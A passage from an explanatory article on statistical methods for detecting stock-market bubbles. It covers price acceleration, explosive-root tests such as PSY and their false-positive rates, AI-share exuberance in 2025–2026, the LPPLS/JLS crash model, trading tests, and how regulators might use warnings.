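If an industry rises 10% in the first year and 100% in the second, it gains 120% in total, and its acceleration is 110 percentage points. If it rises 50% in each year, it gains 125% and its acceleration is 75 points.

They compared this and ten other characteristics between the run-ups that crashed and those that did not. Volatility and turnover (the fraction of a company's stock that changes hands) are percentile ranks among all stocks. Issuance is the fraction of companies whose share count rose by at least 5% in a year.

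| Characteristic at the end of the run-up | US, crashed | US, did not crash | t-statistic, US | t-statistic, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (points) | 123 | 91 | 2.99 | 5.18 |
| Volatility rank | 51 | 49 | 0.46 | 5.50 |
| Change in volatility rank over a year | +9 | −3 | 2.61 | 1.77 |
| Companies issuing shares | 34% | 22% | 2.17 | 1.57 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 | −0.67 | 0.44 |

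The t-statistic is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant. With 11 characteristics tested, some could pass that threshold by luck. A strict correction raises it to 3.01 at the 5% level and 2.75 at the 10% level. Acceleration in the American data is significant at the 10% level after this correction, but just misses the 5% level. Turnover was high in both groups and did not help to tell them apart, despite its reputation as a sign of a mania.

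Steady growth also scores well above zero on this measure, so a high score could reflect a large rise instead of an accelerating one. As a rough check, the averages imply that the American industries that crashed had gained about 49% in the first year and 82% in the second, while the others had gained 51% and then 60%. Growth sped up more before the crashes, but some acceleration is inevitable in both groups because an industry usually crosses the 100% line during a burst of growth.

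The extra growth came mainly from the market itself, which had risen about 58% before the crashes and 30% before the other outcomes. Both groups had beaten the market by nearly the same margin, 114 and 111 percentage points. High acceleration may therefore indicate a general boom in share prices as much as a frenzy in one industry.

The results for later returns fit this reading. In the American sample, an extra 10 points of acceleration was associated with a return about 4.6 points lower over the next two years, measured against the safe interest rate. This link is borderline (t-statistic of −1.85) and weaker still when returns are measured against the market. In the foreign sample, the effect was about half as large but statistically much clearer.

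Greenwood and colleagues tested each characteristic separately. Acceleration, rising volatility and share issuance may all reflect the same overheated markets, so these results don't show how much acceleration improves predictions once the others are known. That would be hard to estimate from only 40 run-ups.

They conclude that their evidence meets Fama's standard, because several characteristics predict both crashes and returns. The acceleration result supports the singularity method's premise that accelerating prices are dangerous, but a single subtraction was enough to show it. To justify the LPPLS model's seven parameters, its supporters could test whether qualified fits separate the 21 crashes from the 19 other outcomes better than this subtraction does.

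### Acceleration in individual shares

Ardila-Alvarez, Forrò and Sornette of ETH Zurich also studied acceleration without fitting a singularity. In *The Acceleration Effect and Gamma Factor in Asset Pricing*, they define acceleration as the change from one period's return to the next. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, they calculate it as a share's return over the latest six months minus its return over the six months before that. Each month they rank shares by this difference, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth.

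The return on this pair of portfolios is their gamma factor. Ardila-Alvarez and colleagues report that it performed better than momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. It also fully accounted for the returns on portfolios sorted by momentum, while momentum could not account for the returns on those sorted by acceleration. They conclude that momentum works because it is an imperfect substitute for acceleration.

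Acceleration therefore predicts gains in this study, and it does so in another study summarised by CXO Advisory. In the second study, shares with very high acceleration beat those with very low acceleration by 6.15 percentage points after an adjustment for momentum, and by 4.5 points after further adjustments. The suggested explanation, which doesn't involve bubbles, is that investors react gradually to news about a company, so a share that has begun to rise faster still has further to rise.

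LeCompte's *Extreme Appreciation as a Stock Crash Indicator* summarises James Xiong's 2013 study of larger American shares from 1960 to 2011. The fifth of shares with the fastest acceleration earned 6% to 7% a year less than the fifth with the slowest.

Differences in how the studies measure acceleration and choose shares probably explain part of the conflict. With the six-month measure, a share that falls 20% and then rises 10% has the same acceleration, 30 points, as one that rises 10% and then 40%. The first may be recovering from bad news, and only the second resembles a bubble. Ranking the whole market by acceleration mixes the two, whereas every industry in *Bubbles for Fama* had already doubled in price.

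The time horizon matters too. The industries that eventually crashed gained 30% on average between meeting the conditions and peaking. An investor who held them for a few months would often have concluded that acceleration predicts gains, but after two years would have concluded that it predicts losses.

The gains are also relevant to the JLS model. In the model's simplest form, faster growth only compensates investors for a higher risk of a crash, so accelerating shares should do no better than others on average. If they do better, investors may be demanding an extra reward for crash risk, or prices may be adjusting slowly to news, which can happen without any crash risk.

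### Explosive-root tests

Economists who look for bubbles in price data more often use explosive-root tests. These begin with much the same regression as the Dickey-Fuller test that Lin and colleagues applied to the gaps between the price and the LPPLS curve:

change in y = α + θ × (previous y) + terms for recent changes + noise.

Here y is usually the logarithm of the price or the ratio of the price to dividends. If θ is zero, y follows a random walk, with steady growth if α is positive. Lin and colleagues looked for a negative θ, but an analyst testing for a bubble looks for a positive one, which means that y grows faster the higher it gets. The name comes from the "root" of the equation, 1 + θ, which is greater than 1 when θ is positive.

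For example, let y be the rise in the logarithm of the price since the start, with α = 0.01 and θ = 0.05 a month. The price grows about 1% a month at first, 2% once it has risen 22%, and 3% once it has risen 49%. The growth rate rises by 5% of its current value each month, as it can with feedback from past returns, so there is no critical time.

The equation tests for faster-than-exponential growth only if y is the logarithm of the price. If y is the price itself, steady growth of 1% a month satisfies the equation with θ = 0.01 and counts as explosive.

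A bubble that inflates and collapses within a long history can look like a random walk overall, so analysts run the regression on many windows. In the 2011 version by Phillips, Wu and Yu, known as PWY, every window starts with the first observation, and each ends one observation later than the last. An early collapse therefore stays in all the later windows and can hide a second bubble.

Phillips, Shi and Yu solved this problem in the PSY test by moving the start as well:

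1. Pick a date.
2. Run the regression on every window that ends on that date and exceeds a minimum length.
3. Keep the largest t-statistic for θ.
4. Compare it with a critical value, the level that a random walk would rarely exceed.
5. Move to the next date and repeat.

With 400 monthly observations, the recommended minimum window is 40 months, and the procedure takes 65,341 regressions. The bubble starts on the first date when the largest statistic exceeds the critical value, and ends on the first later date when it falls below that value. Analysts can require a minimum duration, such as a year, to exclude brief episodes.

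The LPPLS confidence indicator uses a similar set of windows but counts all the qualified fits, while PSY keeps only the most extreme window. The main difference, though, is that an LPPLS fit predicts a date for the end of the bubble, however unreliable, while PSY can detect the end only after it has happened. PSY tests for mild explosiveness, meaning a root only slightly above 1, and prices must stop behaving that way before the test can show that the episode is over.

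*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) reports that the PWY test dates the Nasdaq bubble from June 1995 to September 2000. The index peaked in March 2000, nearly five years after the start signal and six months before the end signal.

### Too many bubbles

Explosive-root tests also produce false positives. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, ran the PSY dating procedure on simulated random walks that contained no bubble. With the usual 5% critical values, they found at least one explosive episode in more than 70% of the samples, and false detections were more common in longer samples.

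This happens because a 5% critical value limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% on any one date, but the dating procedure applies it on every date. If the tests were independent, 24 of them would give a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly, but a price history of several hundred months provides many opportunities for a false alarm.

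A second cause is steady growth. Analysts usually take their critical values from random walks whose average growth is tiny compared with the noise, but share prices tend to rise over the long run. In a single regression on a random walk without growth, the test statistic exceeds about −0.07 only 5% of the time, so analysts treat any higher value as a sign of explosive growth. If steady growth dominates the noise, the statistic follows a bell curve centred on zero and exceeds −0.07 about half the time.

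Varying dividend growth also causes problems for bubble tests. Caravello and colleagues simulated share prices that always equalled their fundamental value, while expected dividend growth drifted up and down. They measured how often the overall PSY test, which gives one result for the whole sample, detected explosive growth at the 5% level.

| Observations | False positives, large-sample critical values | False positives, critical values adjusted for sample size |
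|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| 200 | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| 400 | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| 800 | 26.0% | 19.1% |

All of these figures should be 5%. A period of high expected dividend growth raises the price relative to dividends, and the price falls again when the period ends, which can look like a bubble bursting.

The remedy is similar to the one Grobys used for the LPPLS residual test. Instead of taking a critical value from a published table, the analyst

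1. estimates a random walk with the same average growth as the real data;
2. generates many artificial histories from it, each as long as the real one;
3. runs the complete dating procedure on each;
4. raises the critical values until only 5% of the histories contain any explosive episode.

This controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole history. Caravello and colleagues warn that allowing for growth in the simulations is only partly effective in samples of realistic size, so they also adjust the significance level. In American share prices and dividends from 1927 to 2020, the number and dates of the apparent bubbles varied considerably with these choices.

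Changing volatility is another source of error, because standard critical values assume that it is constant. Sarkar and Wells therefore calibrate their thresholds on simulations with persistent swings in volatility. They also use separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble, since prices behave differently once they have been explosive. Their start threshold is the level that a random walk exceeds 10% of the time, and they apply it every day, so repeated testing can still produce false signals. They reduce this problem by ignoring signals that last less than two months.

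### AI shares

Sarkar and Wells applied their test to 12 technology and chip companies. They found exuberance starting in September 2025 for TSMC and in October 2025 for Alphabet and Micron, and all three episodes were still under way when the data ended in 2026. They give the dates of Nvidia's episode as November 2023 to September 2024 in one place and January to August 2024 in another. They found no exuberance in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

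Their study gives no critical time. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also gives none. It compares several methods without making new estimates, and concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", for example among speculative data centres and application companies with thin profits.

Share issuance, one of the warning signs in Greenwood and colleagues' *Bubbles for Fama*, has increased. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that the fund manager Owen Lamont now puts the chance of an AI bubble at 70%, partly because American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in a year. SpaceX's stock market debut accounts for $2.2 trillion of that. *Bubbles for Fama* counts the number of companies that issue shares, so one giant offering would barely affect its measure.

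In early December 2026, AI shares were recovering from a November sell-off, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The Nasdaq closed at 24,800 on 1 December. On 4 December it fell 2.36%, led by Nvidia, which dropped after a report that it was delaying its quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

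## Can anyone act on a warning?

In the JLS model, every rational investor knows the critical time, t_c, but none can profit from knowing it. The price grows just fast enough to compensate investors for the risk of a crash, so an investor who sells avoids a possible loss but gives up an equally valuable gain.

The expected gain is zero whatever the size of the risk. If the crash hazard rate tripled, the price would grow three times as fast, offsetting the added risk.

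The model works only if the crash is uncertain. If traders knew the price would collapse at t_c, some would sell the day before, others would sell a day earlier to beat them, and so on, and the bubble would never form. Johansen and colleagues therefore call the chance that a bubble reaches t_c without a crash crucial to their theory.

Feigenbaum wrote that anyone who accepts the model might as well try to invent "a perpetual motion machine" as use it to make money. The model assumes that abnormal profits do not exist, so if a strategy based on log-periodic oscillations earned them, that would be evidence against the model.

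Sornette and Johansen repeated the earlier answer to Ilinski, that returns average zero only when crashes are included. They added that researchers could test for abnormal profits, and mentioned a private test with "positive results". Feigenbaum replied that investors cannot count on a crash not happening. His logic is right, because a strategy that beats the market over many bubbles contradicts the zero-return condition.

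Johansen and colleagues offer a better defence in the original paper, where they describe efficient markets as a first approximation from which researchers can measure departures. If the market accounts for crash risk only roughly, the price will sometimes grow too slowly to compensate for the risk, and an investor who measures the risk better can gain by selling. But the method infers crash risk from the price, so the price must reflect the risk accurately enough for this investor to detect it while still being wrong enough to leave a profit.

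### Models with a better strategy

Herdegen and Herrmann (2017) connected the JLS model with another mathematical approach to bubbles, which describes the price as a "strict local martingale". Such a price is a fair bet from moment to moment, but someone who holds the asset for long enough loses on average. The original JLS model never behaves this way, but they showed that relaxed versions can, even with the same log-periodic hazard rate.

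In the simplest JLS model, a crash removes a fixed share of the price. In the later "efficient crashes" model by Sornette and his co-authors, a crash brings the price back close to normal, so the potential fall grows with the bubble, and so does the return that investors require. In *Crash sensitive Kelly strategy built on a modified Kreuser Sornette bubble model*, Sornette, Gerlach and Kreuser (2020) combine a version of this model with the Kelly criterion to decide how much to invest. The criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so penalises large losses heavily.

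A simplified calculation shows how this works. If we ignore interest and ordinary price noise, the best fraction of wealth to hold in the asset is

f = (1/k) × (1 − kh/μ),

where k is the share of the price lost in a crash, h is the hazard rate and μ is the growth rate before a crash. In the JLS model μ equals kh, so f is zero and a Kelly investor stays out.

Now suppose that investors earn extra for bearing the risk. The price is 43% above normal, so a crash back to normal would erase 30% of it. With a hazard rate of 40% a year, growth of 12% a year would offset the expected loss, but the price grows 15%, three points more. The formula gives f = 67%. If the price then climbs to twice its normal level, a crash would erase half of it. With the same hazard rate, offsetting the expected loss takes 20% growth, so the same three extra points bring growth to 23%, and f drops to 26%. The investor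 sells gradually as the bubble grows, without having to predict when it will end.

The profit is a reward for bearing risk, so it is compatible with rational pricing. But the strategy is fragile because the reward is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the hazard rate in the first case is really 50% instead of 40%, the reward disappears and the right holding is zero.

Sornette, Gerlach and Kreuser tested their strategy on 20 share indexes over three decades, using past prices to choose each investment. They tuned its settings to maximise the accuracy of its trades, weighted by return.

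### From an alarm to a probability

Most investors have the simpler question of how likely a crash is after an alarm. Suppose that a crash occurs in 5% of half-years, and that the alarm sounds before 60% of crashes and in 10% of half-years without a crash. Then, as in the earlier example with 1,000 periods, the chance of a crash is only 24% after an alarm, compared with 2.3% when there is no alarm.

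| False-alarm rate | Alarms in 1,000 half-years | Chance of a crash after an alarm | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 61% | 47% |
| 5% | 78 | 39% | 19% |
| 10% | 125 | 24% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 220 | 14% | 4.7% |

The last column shows how much the price must rise in a half-year without a crash for holding to do as well as selling, assuming a crash leaves the price 30% lower. When the false-alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance of a crash falls from 24% to 14% and the break-even gain halves.

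Bubbles often grow faster than that. On the example curve from the first section, the price rises about 16% between a year and six months before t_c. An investor who sold then because of a 24% chance of a crash would lose on average.

Sornette and Johansen report a much better record for Hong Kong. They fitted the curve to 18-month windows of the Hang Seng index from 1980 to 1999, moving forward a week at a time, and obtained nine alarms. By their strictest count, five came before falls of about 30% to 50% and four were false. No alarm came before a 25% fall in 1990. They divide the 20 years into 120 two-month periods, six of which had a crash, so the base rate is again 5%. But the false-alarm rate is only 3.5%, and the chance of a crash after an alarm was 56%. They calculate that luck would produce such a record about four times in a million.

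Feigenbaum found the result suspiciously good. The index had at least eight falls of 10% or more in those years, or one every two and a half years. He suggested that the filters might reject any window that contains a large fall. An alarm would then mean only that the market had gone a while without a crash, and in such a volatile market another would come soon anyway. Sornette and Johansen could have checked this by comparing their alarms with a rule that warns after any 18 months without a large fall. They also ran the search after the events.

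### Trading tests

Yan and colleagues built a trading rule from their alarm index for rebounds and applied it to the S&P 500 from 1975 to 2009. The rule is to buy a set number of days after the alarm index passes a threshold and sell once the alarm index has stayed below that threshold for ten days. They compared two versions of the rule with 1,000 strategies that traded at random times but held shares for just as long.

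| | Threshold 0.2, 10-day wait | Threshold 0.7, 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 77 | 38 |
| Profitable trades | 66% | 66% |
| Time invested | 15% | 5% |
| Total logarithmic return | 95% | 45% |
| Return above Treasury bills | 67% | 35% |
| Random strategies that did at least as well | 5.5% | 5.8% |

Both versions narrowly miss significance at the conventional 5% level. They also earned less than an investor who bought the index in 1975 and kept it. Yan and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because their rule is seldom in the market.

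A fairer comparison would assume that the money sits in Treasury bills between trades. The table implies that bills paid about 5.4% a year during the first version's trades. If they had paid that rate throughout, an investor using that version would have multiplied their money by almost 13, compared with almost 14 for the index without dividends. This is a good result for someone exposed to shares only 15% of the time. But dividends would put the index well ahead, and the test does not subtract trading costs. If each purchase and sale together cost 0.2%, 77 trades would take about 15 points off the 67.

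LeCompte, in *Technical Analysis of Market Bubbles and Anti-bubbles*, concludes that such methods may offer some edge in timing market extremes. He warns that there are few events, the rules are complex, and developers of such programs usually try many versions, some of which will do well by luck. Most investors would also find the method hard to carry out.

Marc (2020), a student at Imperial College London, independently tested a trading strategy in *Prediction of financial bubbles and backtesting of a trading strategy*. The strategy buys when the confidence indicator detects a bubble and when a related indicator suggests that a negative bubble is about to end. An improved version sells on a strong signal that the bubble is ending. Marc tested the strategy on several kinds of asset, with Bitcoin as the main example, and concluded that it works. However, Bitcoin rose roughly tenfold between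 the start of 2017 and September 2020, so almost any rule that bought during rises would have made money. A convincing test would compare the strategy with a simple trend-following rule.

### Leaving too early

An investor who correctly predicts a crash can still lose by selling before it. If the price rises 30% after the sale, it must then fall more than 23% before the investor can buy back for less. Even after its 2015 crash, China's CSI 300 was about 16% higher than at the indicator's warning in November 2014, so an investor who sold at the warning and bought back after the crash would have done worse than one who did nothing.

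Betting on a fall is harder still. If the price doubles first, short sellers lose as much as they received for the borrowed shares, and the lender may close their position before the crash. Put options limit the loss, but they can expire before the price falls, as happened to the fund that bet against Japanese bonds in 1995.

Professionals may prefer to stay in a bubble that they recognise. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) model rational traders who could end a bubble by selling together but cannot coordinate. Each trader also has a reason to keep holding the asset and try to sell just before the others, so the bubble can last a long time.

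Belak, Christensen and Menkens (2016) study an investor who receives bubble warnings but has no idea how likely a crash is, when it might come or how large it might be. This investor prepares for the worst case. A simple rule in the same spirit is to cap the possible loss, so someone who can afford to lose 10% of their wealth and fears that shares could halve would hold at most 20% in shares after a warning. This rule suits a method whose dates and probabilities are unreliable, but the investor misses most of the gains during each false alarm.

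### Can a warning change the outcome?

Sornette and Johansen describe three possible outcomes of publishing a correct warning. If nobody believes it, the market crashes anyway and critics call the forecast lucky. If everybody believes it, they panic and cause the crash. If just enough people believe it, they sell early, the bubble deflates and the forecast looks wrong. The last case makes it hard to score forecasts, because the most useful warnings would count as false alarms.

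A warning might also prolong a bubble. Marc's strategy buys when the indicator detects one, and if many traders did the same, their purchases would push the price up further. But Abreu and Brunnermeier find that news can have an effect out of proportion to its content if it gives traders a common moment to sell. A prominent warning could provide that moment even if its analysis were worthless.

There is little evidence from real markets on whether publishing a forecast affects prices. Yan and colleagues report that the press covered the group's July 2009 forecast for Shanghai. The index kept rising until 4 August, so the warning did not cause an immediate panic. It could have contributed to the later fall, but one case cannot show whether it did. Researchers could test for an effect by making many forecasts, publishing a random half, sealing the rest and comparing the outcomes of the two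 halves.

Simulations suggest that a few well-informed traders could make bubbles smaller. In *Market Impact and Performance of Arbitrageurs of Financial Bubbles*, Sornette and Westphal (2019) added "dragon riders", traders who diagnose bubbles from past prices and trade on the diagnosis, to a simulated market of fundamentalists and noise traders. When dragon riders held up to 10% of the wealth, prices were less volatile and bubbles peaked at lower levels. But the simulated bubbles come from the kind of feedback that dragon riders look for, so their diagnoses are probably more reliable than they would be in a real market.

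### What a regulator could do

A central bank or bank regulator can benefit from knowing the probability of a crash even if an investor cannot profit from it. Price growth may compensate shareholders for the risk of a crash, but it does not compensate depositors, taxpayers or people who lose their jobs when banks fail. A regulator can also act without a precise date, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital or by limiting how much people can borrow against shares and houses.

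Suppose tighter limits cost the economy 1 unit for each half-year they apply, and save 10 units if a crash comes. With the alarm from the earlier example, the limits would apply in 125 of 1,000 half-years, 30 of which have a crash, so they would cost 125 units and save 300. Permanent limits would cost 1,000 and save only 500. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 20%, using the alarm would cost 220 units, which is still less than the 300 saved. The alarm would stop being worth using at a false-alarm rate of about 28%.

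Sornette and colleagues hope the method will help decision makers reduce the harm from excessive borrowing, and Yan and colleagues suggest that central banks could combine it with their databases on banks and companies. Combining them makes sense because a regulator can see who has borrowed against the rising asset, which the price does not show. A share bubble that investors financed with their own savings may need no response, while a smaller one financed by banks could be dangerous.

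A regulator also has to consider its own effect on the market, because it cannot act unnoticed as a small investor can. Westphal (2021) uses simulated markets to study strategies that try to prevent bubbles as well as those that exploit them. If a regulator tightens lending rules because of an alarm, traders may take that as a signal to sell. It would be safer to raise banks' capital requirements early, while the banks can still absorb losses.
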